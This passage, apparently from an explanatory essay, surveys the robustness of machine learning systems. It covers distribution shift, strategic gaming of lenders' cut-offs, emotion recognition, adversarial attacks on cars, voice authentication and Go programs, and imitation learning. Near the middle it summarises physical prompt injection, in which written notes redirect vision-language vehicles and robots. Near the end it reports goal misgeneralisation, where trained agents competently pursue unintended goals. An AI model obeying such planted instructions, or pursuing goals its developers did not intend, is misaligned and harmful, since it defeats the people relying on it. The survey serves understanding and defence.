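They partly blamed changes to Google's own search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and to list possible diagnoses when people typed in symptoms. These features probably led healthy people to search for flu more often. Improving the search engine therefore damaged another Google product that relied on its records.

In 2020 the pandemic abruptly changed what people bought. *Fortune* reported in June that the accuracy of Instacart's model for predicting whether a grocery item would be in stock had fallen from 93% to 61% as shoppers emptied the stores. Fraud detection suffered too. Featurespace, which makes fraud-detection software, told *MIT Technology Review* in May of a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. Such software tends to flag unusual, mid-priced purchases like these, but the buyers were just stuck at home. No amount of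 data from 2019 would have contained this pattern, which limits the case for training on broad data. Retraining on data from recent weeks helps, but only after the errors have begun.

### A cut-off that people can reach

People often try to influence a model when a decision depends on it, though nobody in those examples did. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his data, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original data, knowing that they will respond in whatever way suits them best.

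Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 100, with equal numbers at every level, and exactly those with an honest score of 60 or more will repay. If nobody tries to raise their score, the lender makes no mistakes with a cut-off of 60. But suppose applicants can buy points, perhaps by opening accounts they don't need. A loan is worth £1,000 to each applicant and a point costs £50, so anyone up to 20 points below the cut-off will pay to reach it. Everyone with an honest score of 40 or more then gets a loan, and a fifth of all applicants get one they won't repay.

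The best cut-off is now 80. Only people whose honest score is at least 60 can afford to reach it, so the lender again makes no mistakes. But good applicants with honest scores between 60 and 80 spend an average of £500 each to prove that they are good.

It gets worse if some people can't play. Let half the applicants be able to buy 20 points and the other half none, and call the cut-off t, somewhere between 60 and 80. The share of wrong decisions is

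½ × (80 − t)/100 + ½ × (t − 60)/100 = 10%.

The cut-off doesn't affect how many mistakes the lender makes, only which kind. At 60, they are all loans to people who bought points to qualify, and at 80, they are all refusals of honest people who couldn't. If people gained the points through a real improvement, such as paying off debts, the lender could keep the cut-off at 60, because those who rose to it would then repay.

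For some kinds of cost, Hardt and colleagues give fast methods that come close to the best possible rule. But *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast method can always find even a rule that small adjustments would not improve.

Perdomo and colleagues put this into a wider theory in 2020, which they called performative prediction. Its subject is any model whose use changes the data it will meet. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a route planner that recommends a quick road to so many drivers that the road becomes slow. The ordinary error R is an average over a fixed distribution. Here the distribution D(θ) depends on the model's own settings θ, so that

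PR(θ) = E[ L(θ, z) ], with z drawn from D(θ).

Repeated retraining can stop short of the best rule. In the version where everyone can buy points, suppose the lender eventually learns who was creditworthy. At a cut-off of 60, applicants with honest scores between 40 and 60 cluster at exactly 60, and none of them will repay. The lender moves the cut-off just above the cluster, and applicants buy enough points to reach it again. This repeats until the cut-off is 70. The applicants clustered there have honest scores from 50 to 70, so half of them are creditworthy, and the lender sees no reason in the data to move the cut-off again. The resulting rule wrongly accepts 10% of all applicants, while a cut-off of 80 would have had no errors.

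Perdomo and colleagues call a resting place like this *performatively stable*. They proved that retraining reaches one if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss is well behaved, though it may not be the best rule. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model's stated probabilities can match the outcomes it helps to cause even when its performative risk is as high as possible, so matching probabilities do not show that the model is a good one. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) concludes that institutions should keep adjusting such systems instead of looking for a resting place, which seems sensible for a lender whose applicants also respond to outside events.

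Unfamiliar and adversarial inputs are hard to separate here. An applicant who opens a spare account because of a lender's rule isn't an attacker in the way that a thief with a cloned voice is, but the lender still receives inputs that are missing from its old data and chosen in response to its rule. Testers can borrow a method from security by listing what applicants can change and how much money or effort each change takes, then working out the applicants' best response before the rule goes live.

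### Emotion recognition

A system can pass every test so far and still be useless if the signal doesn't carry the information it is meant to detect. Its output is robust if it stays steady when irrelevant things change, but it is valid only if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Software that reads emotions from faces is the standard example of a system that can be robust without being valid.

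A 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues of research on faces and emotion found that people scowl about 30% of the time when they are angry, which is more often than chance would predict. They also scowl when they are concentrating or have heard a bad joke, and expressions vary with culture and situation. Suppose customers are angry 5% of the time, and scowl in 30% of angry moments and 5% of other moments (both 5% figures are made up for the arithmetic). Even a camera that detected scowls perfectly would miss 70% of the anger, and only 24% of the scowls it flagged would come from angry customers.

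Defenders reply that the review criticised too simple a version of the method. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used a neural network to look for 16 kinds of facial expression in six million videos from 144 countries. They reported that particular expressions tended to go with particular settings, such as weddings or fireworks, in similar ways around the world. Defenders, including Cowen, who later founded Hume AI, argue that a system that combines fine differences in expression with the voice and the setting can learn a lot that a system that only detects scowls can't.

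The study is good evidence that expressions aren't random, but weaker evidence about feelings, because the network had learned its categories from human raters' judgements of other people's faces, and because a pattern across millions of videos may reveal little about one person in a job interview.

In tests by Ayllon and colleagues, the best model chose the right emotion from 48 labels for 22.7% of voice clips, compared with about 2% for guessing. When the models only had to say which of two clips expressed an emotion more strongly, the best was right 88.5% of the time, which would be useful for sorting recordings of calls. In both tests, the correct answers came from labels and scores that people had given the clips, so the results measure agreement with listeners and don't establish what the speakers felt.

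Developers could test validity more directly by comparing the model's output with speakers' own reports or later behaviour. A bank might check whether callers marked as angry closed their accounts more often than other callers. If the bank wants to predict closures, it could train a model to do that directly instead of detecting anger.

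## Whether attacks matter outside the laboratory

Many people who defend real systems think attacks computed from a model's gradients matter little outside the laboratory, because there are easier ways to get past a filter or fool a camera. They think criminals don't need to know how a model works inside, just as a loan applicant can game a lender's cut-off without that knowledge. Other researchers are not reassured by the small number of known incidents, because few people have yet had a reason to attack a car's camera, and a successful attack might be mistaken for an ordinary error.

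### Real attackers guess

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argued that attackers use simple tactics, which is why security staff have given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found none caused by an adversarial example. They then obtained data from a security company whose model detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the model could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found decades-old tricks.

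Sceptics attribute this to the effort that attacks take. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past detectors they couldn't inspect. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Real systems also have more than one layer of defence. Facebook's spam filter mixes trained models with other checks and doesn't respond at once, so a spammer can't easily tell which layer caught a message.

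This evidence can miss the most successful attacks. The 9,000 pages were the ones the model was unsure about. A fully successful attack would have made the model confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the experts. The incident database likewise includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, and answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, but it cites the same group and adds no new search.

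Attackers may also be able to find the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined the model that Gmail used to identify file types and send each attachment to a suitable malware scanner. Changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled the model in 90% of cases, and Google has since deployed a defence. The researchers used gradients, but they note that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the ones that help. This would take more attempts, but that matters little to someone with a copy of the model, and Google had published this one.

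A phishing page that fools a detector must still fool a person for the attack to succeed. Apruzzese, Conti and Wang showed phishing pages to 470 people and found that most of the altered pages deceived them about as well as unaltered ones. Participants noticed added typing errors more easily than a changed background.

### The stop-sign dispute

In the best-known physical attack, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, arranged to look like graffiti (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*). A classifier then classified the sign as a different one, which the researchers had chosen in advance, in all of the laboratory photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

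The team had built its own classifier and had full access to it. The classifier also received pictures already cropped to the sign, whereas a car has to find the sign first.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, thought that movement would defeat such attacks. A sign looks larger to the camera as a car approaches, and a pattern that works at one size may fail at another. They printed altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, a standard detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by one of the stronger attacks. At a metre and a half, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack made almost no difference. They wrote that if nobody could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints, adversarial examples might be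 "a curiosity with little practical impact".

The paper's results were less clear than its title suggests. At the longer distance, the detector missed almost three quarters of the unaltered signs, which left few detections for an attack to prevent. One attack on a separate classifier worked better from further away, cutting recognition from 30% to 7%.

In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) designed adversarial patterns to work on average over many viewpoints. They 3D-printed a toy turtle and photographed it 100 times from different positions. An ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labelled a printed baseball an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in ten. Changing the viewpoint therefore does not protect a classifier in general, though it does defeat attacks that don't account for it.

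The sceptics then narrowed their claim to detectors, which search a whole scene for objects. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the stickered signs did not fool them. Two months later, three of the original sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, fooled two such detectors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) reported that their attack also worked with physical objects, but needed large changes to the sign.

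### Cars that people can buy

None of those experiments involved a commercial car. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) described the first successful attack on one, using altered speed-limit signs in real driving. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, described a broader test that better supported the sceptics. It tried published attacks on four production cars. Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 failed and two worked every time.

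Part of the reason is that many commercial systems remember a sign once they have recognised it, until the car has passed. Suppose the camera gets n separate looks at a sign and an attack succeeds on each look with probability q. Hiding a real sign requires success on every look, while making the car see a false one requires success only once:

P(hide) = qⁿ and P(false sign) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If an attack has an independent chance q = 0.5 of succeeding on each of n = 10 video frames, and the car accepts a sign after one sighting, the attacker hides a real sign 0.1% of the time and plants a false one 99.9% of the time. The real gap is smaller because successive frames are far from independent and a car may require several sightings. Planting a sign is still easier than hiding one, because accepting a sign that appears in only some frames protects against hiding but helps planting.

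In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested pictures that resemble street art or logos but that a car reads as a traffic sign. They drove cars from two leading brands past the pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each arrangement, while an observer in the back seat watched the car's display. A false 5 km/h limit or "children crossing" sign appeared on the display in 97% of the runs. When the team showed such pictures to 121 people, 21% thought they saw a real sign.

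These results are hard to dismiss as a laboratory effect, because the team had no access to the cars' software. But the real cars only displayed a symbol on the dashboard, and the team tested braking only in simulation, where the car stopped for a false stop sign in all ten runs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier finding that an attack can make a detector miss more than 70% of objects without changing the car's behaviour, because tracking and planning compensate for the missed detections. Signs also matter less to a car that checks speed limits against a map.

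These weaknesses can also cause failures without an attacker. According to Ben-Gurion University's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, Teslas using Autopilot hit about 16 stationary emergency vehicles between 2018 and 2021. The researchers found that flashing emergency lights could push a detector's confidence below the level at which it reports an object. They don't know whether any carmaker uses the detectors they tested, so the link to the crashes is a guess. If it is correct, someone could deliberately cause the same failure with a flashing light and no computation.

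### Umbrellas, patches and written notes

Drones that follow a person by camera are vulnerable to the same kind of attack as cars. In *FlyTrap* (2025), a patterned umbrella drew such drones closer to the person holding it, and the attack worked on three commercial drone models. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so not just any umbrella works. A pattern designed against a different tracking model also failed, so an attacker can't count on one pattern working against every tracking model.

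Some newer systems replace the detector with a vision-language model, which takes a written request such as "locate the person" and returns the coordinates of a box. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) compared five small models of this kind with six detectors in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. For each model, they designed a square patch for a person to wear on the chest. They pasted the patches into photographs digitally and never printed them, so the results show how vulnerable the models are but not whether the patches would still work when worn on a creased shirt and captured by a camera.

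A patch might hide someone just by covering them. To exclude that, Liang and colleagues first pasted in a plain grey square and counted only the images in which the model still found the person. If G is the set of those images, and fᵢ is 1 when the patch then makes the model fail on image i and 0 when it doesn't, the success rate of the attack is

(1/|G|) Σ fᵢ, summed over the images in G.

On images like those used to design the patches, the detectors failed 18% to 78% of the time and the vision-language models 9% to 58%. The team then tested the same patches on 999 street scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the first kind of image, followed by the figure for the Waymo scenes.

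| Model | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s, detector | 78.3%, 86.1% | 72.8%, 81.5% | 0.0%, 0.0% | 5.5%, 4.6% |
| GDINO-Tiny, detector | 63.6%, 62.1% | 49.4%, 8.8% | 3.4%, 16.6% | 10.8%, 36.7% |
| GDINO-Base, detector | 54.9%, 40.2% | 29.9%, 1.4% | 10.7%, 18.0% | 14.3%, 20.9% |
| InternVL3-2B, vision-language | 57.7%, 35.4% | 56.7%, 4.6% | 0.0%, 1.3% | 1.0%, 29.5% |

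InternVL3-2B failed less often on the Waymo scenes, but most of its failures were now boxes in the wrong place. Without a patch, it found the person in only 27.6% of these scenes, so its figures rest on 305 images. Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes more dangerous than missing ones, because a later stage can detect that a box is missing but cannot distinguish a wrong box from a right one. A box around the patch is also smaller than one around the person, which could make the person seem further away.

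That argument works for a robot told to follow a person who is known to be there. It works less well for a car detecting pedestrians, because a missed pedestrian and an empty road both produce no bounding box. The car would need another sensor to catch the error.

The comparison of these models also depends on how the request is worded, so a ranking based on one prompt is not very reliable. MiniCPM-V 4.6 had the lowest failure rate on the familiar images, at 9.2%, but the same patch made it fail on 42.7% of them when the team rephrased the request.

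Models that can read are open to a cruder attack, in which someone leaves a written instruction where the camera will see it. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this on a small vehicle whose model chose among actions such as stopping, turning and moving forward. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time across the models tested, though less often from further away, where the letters were hard to read. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested notes left in a robot's workspace, but it used still photographs, so it measured the models' plans and not a robot's movements. These attacks weaken the sceptics' argument about cost because they require only a pen and paper.

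### From hidden commands to cloned voices

Early attacks on speech recognition used commands that people could not understand or could not hear. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, instead altered existing recordings. They chose ten wrong sentences for each of 100 speech clips, and made Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser transcribe the clip as the chosen sentence every time. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the original, with a peak about one thirty-fifth as high. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe classical music as speech, or transcribe nothing when someone was speaking.

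The attack needed full access to the recogniser, and the team fed the sound in as a file instead of playing it aloud. *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) notes that adding noise too faint to hear stopped most of these recordings from working. A later attack worked through a loudspeaker, but its makers had tested it only on music. A thief on a bank's phone line needs sound that still works after passing through a microphone, background noise and compression, and usually has no copy of the recogniser.

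If a bank checks identity by voice, a thief may be able to get into an account with an AI copy of the customer's voice. *Speaker verification* compares a caller's voice with a stored recording and accepts the caller if the match scores above a threshold. In February 2023, Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, used an AI copy of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank. The first copy failed, but a more natural-sounding one worked. He also had to give his date of birth, which is often easy for someone else to find out.

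*Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) measured how often an attack could get past systems that try to detect fake speech. The attack fooled some of the weaker systems up to 99% of the time within six attempts. Against Amazon's call-centre service, it succeeded 10% of the time on a single four-second attempt and more than 40% of the time within thirty seconds. These two figures are consistent, because five independent attempts at 10% each give 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. At that rate, a thief allowed three calls a day, with one attempt per call, would have a 27% chance of getting in on the first day and an 89% chance within a week. Limiting failed attempts would help a great deal, as would requiring something other than a voice.

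Banks can also run a detector for synthetic speech, but these detectors, like other AI systems, have trouble with unfamiliar inputs. They learn the traces that particular speech generators leave, and a new generator leaves different ones. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (Müller et al., 2022) collected about 38 hours of real and fake recordings of politicians and other celebrities. Detectors that had done well on the standard benchmark did far worse on these recordings, in some cases by as much as 1,000%.

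*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in 2025, repeated the exercise with material that had circulated online in 2024. The AUC of leading open-source audio detectors was 48% lower than on older benchmarks. A fall of that size would take a detector from an AUC near 1 to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors and models trained further on the new material did better but still fell short of human forensic analysts. Retraining helps, as advocates of broad data would expect, but defenders can do it only after obtaining the new generator's output.

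Low base rates are a problem here too. If one call in 10,000 uses a cloned voice, a detector that is wrong 5% of the time will flag more than 500 genuine customers for every fake it catches. The bank can ask every flagged caller another question, but it can't treat them all as thieves.

### What attackers have done

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a list of attacks on AI systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed the list's "real-world" cases and found that some were the work of academics with no malicious aim, in situations where it is unclear who would want to carry out the attack. The criticism is fair, but other entries are ordinary crimes. In one, two people in China got past a government face-recognition check by feeding it videos made from photographs, and issued fake tax invoices worth about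 $77 million. In another, a man claimed American unemployment benefits in other people's names, using fake driving licences that showed him in different wigs.

People evade content filters on a much larger scale. After the Christchurch mosque shootings in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the killer's video in 24 hours and found more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people had filmed a screen playing the video or changed the picture's framing. Gilmer and colleagues had this behaviour in mind when they objected to tests based on tiny pixel changes.

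Armies have long used decoys, and Ukraine has built wooden copies of rocket launchers to draw Russian missiles. Such decoys mainly deceive people, but some deception now seems to be aimed at software. In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Russia had laid tyres across the wings of its bombers and that many image-recognition models struggled to identify them as aircraft. Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes an exercise in which eight US Marines tried to sneak up on a robot that had learned to detect people walking. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted, two who hid under a cardboard box and one who dressed as a tree.

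In most of these cases, as with the phishing pages, the attacker produced something the model had not been trained on and didn't need to calculate anything. A system that handles unfamiliar inputs badly is therefore easy to attack, and a developer who has tested it only against small pixel changes may have missed this weakness.

The sceptics are right that optimised attacks are rare. The search of the incident database found none, while one company's phishing detector had 9,000 doubtful pages in a month. Their argument that such attacks take too much effort is getting weaker. Ma and colleagues needed 27 minutes of computation to produce a false sign, and Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour on one graphics card to produce an adversarial recording. The need for expertise was a larger obstacle, but AI agents can already do some of the expert work, and have broken published image defences.

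Even when an attack can be automated, someone needs a reason to carry it out. A thief can use a cloned voice to empty a bank account, but earns nothing by making a stranger's car misread a speed limit, and a vandal who wants to cause a crash can take down the stop sign. Banks should therefore expect voice-cloning attacks on their phone lines now. Carmakers have more time, but they can't safely infer from a lack of recorded attacks that their cameras would withstand someone with a reason to fool them.

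## Whether a short list of actions limits the harm

Mistakes should matter less when a system can take only a few actions. The bank's voice interface has a short menu of actions, whereas a chatbot can write any sentence. The bank can therefore list every possible output in advance and work out the worst result of each. It can also add a filter that replaces some actions with a safe default, such as passing the call to a person.

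This argument for containment is strongest when the harm from each action is limited. If no action can do more than c in harm, then n actions cannot do more than nc. Suppose the bank caps each voice transfer at £200 and allows three a day. A thief who fools the model every time still gets at most £600 a day from one customer. This limit does not depend on the training data, the attacker's skill or the model's accuracy.

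It is harder to set a limit on harm when the harm an action causes depends on the situation. Braking is harmless on an empty road but dangerous just in front of a lorry. Repetition also makes it much harder to list the possible outcomes. A system that chooses among four actions 20 times in a row can produce 4²⁰ sequences, or about a trillion.

### How errors build up

Suppose a system makes the right decision 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that 1,000 decisions in a row are all correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At ten decisions a second, the system makes 1,000 decisions in 100 seconds. To have a 99% chance of making no errors in that time, it would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

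That calculation can be too pessimistic, because a car that steers slightly wrong can often correct itself a tenth of a second later. It can also be too optimistic, because one error can make the next more likely. This is a particular risk in imitation learning, where a policy learns by copying recordings of an expert. A good driver rarely drifts towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. When the policy makes a small error and the car drifts, the camera shows a view that was missing from the training data. This distribution shift, caused by the policy's own error, makes another error more likely, and the car may drift further.

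Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance of an error in the kinds of situation the expert met, and T the number of decisions in the task. In the worst case, the policy gets every decision wrong after its first error. A first error at step t then costs T − t + 1 mistakes, so the expected total is at most

ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2,

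which grows with the square of the task's length. If errors did not lead to more errors, the expected total would be only εT. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, that is one mistake on average, while the worst case averages about 368.

The remedy is to train the policy on the situations that its own errors produce. *DAgger*, a method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), does this in four steps:

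1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain, and repeat.

The policy now has examples of how to get back from the kerb, and the expected number of mistakes grows roughly in proportion to T instead of T². *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) later showed that, under certain conditions, a policy trained only on recordings can also avoid the quadratic growth if developers choose the training loss well.

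DAgger needs an expert who can label thousands of strange situations, and a place where a half-trained policy can make mistakes safely. It also covers only the situations that the policy reaches during training, and an opponent can steer the policy into others.

### Go as a test

The board game Go is a good test of whether restricting actions limits harm, because both sides have so few options. Players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than their opponent. On each turn a player can only place a stone on one of 361 points or pass, so an attacker can't alter pixels or hold up a written note. But the game has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so a system with few available moves can still face a vast number of situations.

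KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates which moves in a position are promising and who will win. The program then searches ahead by playing out promising moves and evaluating the positions they lead to. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches on each move, and more visits make it stronger. When Shin Jinseo, the world's top professional, played KataGo in 2026, he received a two-stone head start and extra time to make the match roughly even, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

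Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo:

1. They froze a copy of KataGo so that it no longer learned. They could run its network on any position but did not use its internal weights.
2. They played a new network, which started with random weights, against the frozen copy many times. The new network learned only from its own moves.
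3. When the new program searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. They started with an early, weaker version of KataGo, and moved on to stronger versions and deeper search as the new program began to win.

The first attack used a program that got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The program won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The team then added an action filter, a fixed rule that let KataGo pass only when doing so could not change the result. The filter stopped the attack and weakened KataGo only slightly, since the patched version won about 46% of games against the unpatched one.

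But repeating the training against the patched program produced a different attack. The adversary builds a group of stones for KataGo to surround, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside and captures it. This *cyclic attack* won all 1,048 games against the patched program when that program played without search, and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. Even at ten million visits, unpatched KataGo lost 72% of games. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo still calculates that it is winning many moves after it can no longer save the ring.

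The adversary is a poor Go player. The website's *Human games* page describes how Tony Wang, a novice on the team, beat it convincingly, although the adversary was at a slight disadvantage because it was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of a human's. Yet it can beat KataGo, which beats professionals, by leading it into one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. Skilled people can also carry out the attack without a computer, and it works against several other Go programs.

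In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer attributes its errors to rare positions and faulty generalisation. He explains that rules of thumb for judging whether a group of stones is safe usually work but fail when the group forms a loop. Such groups are very rare in games KataGo plays against itself, so it has had little chance to learn the exceptions. People usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

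### Three defences and their limits

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to fix this. The first came from KataGo's developers, who had started well under 1% of training games from cyclic positions added by hand. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary. The team then trained that adversary further against the retrained program, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. The extra training took 8% as much computation as the defence had.

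For the second defence, the team trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

For the third, the team replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. Some had suspected that the older design couldn't track a large ring. Playing at 65,536 visits, the new program lost 78% of games to an adversary trained further against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played it before.

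The table compares these results with others by the same team, including one reported by Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Board*.

| KataGo's defence | Attack | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
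| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack, which does not use a ring, leads KataGo to give away two stones that it can't win back because a rule forbids repeating positions.

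The defences did help. The nine rounds made new attacks harder to train, and one new attack that won 81% of games at 512 visits almost stopped working at 4,096. Training against a fixed attack also took much less computation than finding a new one. A defender with enough different attacks to train on might therefore close most of the gaps, though in the nine rounds the search for attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence.

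There are also too many kinds of ring to cover easily. In an online comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer says that rings can vary in size, in the safety of the group inside, and in whether they contain another ring, among other things. Each adversary probably stops searching after finding one or two weak combinations of these features, so even a long list of known attacks may miss most of the weaknesses.

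A mixed network design has shown some promise. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two kinds of layer and cut the original attack's estimated chance of success from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 recorded games. But they did not train a new adversary against the improved network, and KataGo's added positions had also worked well until someone trained a new adversary against them.

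KataGo has changed since these attacks. In the interview, Wu says it now judges correctly the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that nobody knows how to make a neural network handle them all reliably. KataGo's training log lists stronger networks from March and April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* says a later release uses transformers. Those networks may resist the published attacks better, but their greater playing strength is poor evidence of this, because the 2022 version was already far stronger than any person.

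An attacker in this experiment could play unlimited games against an opponent that never changed. A limit on calls would make the bank's voice interface much harder to practise on, though an attacker might practise on a copy or a similar system instead, as attackers can with image classifiers.

### Skilled action towards the wrong target

A policy can also fail with no opponent and its skills intact. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a trained system still acts competently in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved it elsewhere, the character still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

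During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" both earned the full reward, so the reward could not be used to tell the two goals apart. The X-ray model that added up a lung shadow and a hospital marker had the same weakness, except that here the output is a whole sequence of actions. Putting the coin in other places in some training levels made the failure less common, but developers can only do this if they realise that the two goals differ.

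This makes containment harder. A system that has lost its skill may behave erratically enough for a filter to detect, but each of the agent's jumps in CoinRun is sensible. A delivery robot that skilfully takes a parcel to the wrong door may still obey every rule about speed, distance and force.

### Robots that take instructions

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and produces movements for a robot. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a failure in such models very like the one in CoinRun. They trained a simulated robot on one group of tasks filmed from the left and another filmed from the right, then swapped the views. An ordinary model never completed the instructed task, and 73% of the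 time it carried out a task that had been paired with that view in training.

The team's remedy, DILL, uses pairs of clips that show the same movements with different camera angles, backgrounds or image quality. One network learns to give both clips in a pair the same description, so the description should leave out their appearance. The robot's model then learns to predict that description for what comes next in the task. With the views swapped, the robot completed 58% of the tasks and did the wrong task at a rate of only 0.05.

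The team also tested several models on LIBERO-Plus, which repeats a standard set of simulated robot tasks with visual changes. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Model | No change | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Average with changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.5 | 1.8 | 69.0 | 81.0 | 21.2 | 43.3 |
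| Ordinary model, same altered data as DILL | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

The two leading models, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, lost 38 and 52 points on average, while DILL lost 12.5. The ordinary model in the third row trained on the same altered images as DILL but lost 44 points, which is evidence that varied data is not enough by itself.

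However, DILL failed almost four times as often as the leading models when conditions were unchanged. A factory with a fixed camera and steady lighting would do better with OpenVLA-OFT, which also performed better with new backgrounds. The comparison also gave the models only an outside view of the scene. A second camera on the robot's wrist might have reduced the drop in performance when the first camera was moved.

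DILL's advantage was clearer on a physical robot. It completed 88.9% of tasks in ordinary conditions, compared with 84.1% for the ordinary model. With shadows, moving backgrounds and clutter that were absent from the paired clips, DILL completed 82.0% and the ordinary model 64.0%.

A limit on force or speed would make all of these failures less harmful, but it would not make the robot do the right task. In a warehouse, a robot that gently puts the wrong box on a shelf is mostly a nuisance. The same mistake with bottles of medicine could be serious, even though the robot's movements are identical.

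### When filters work

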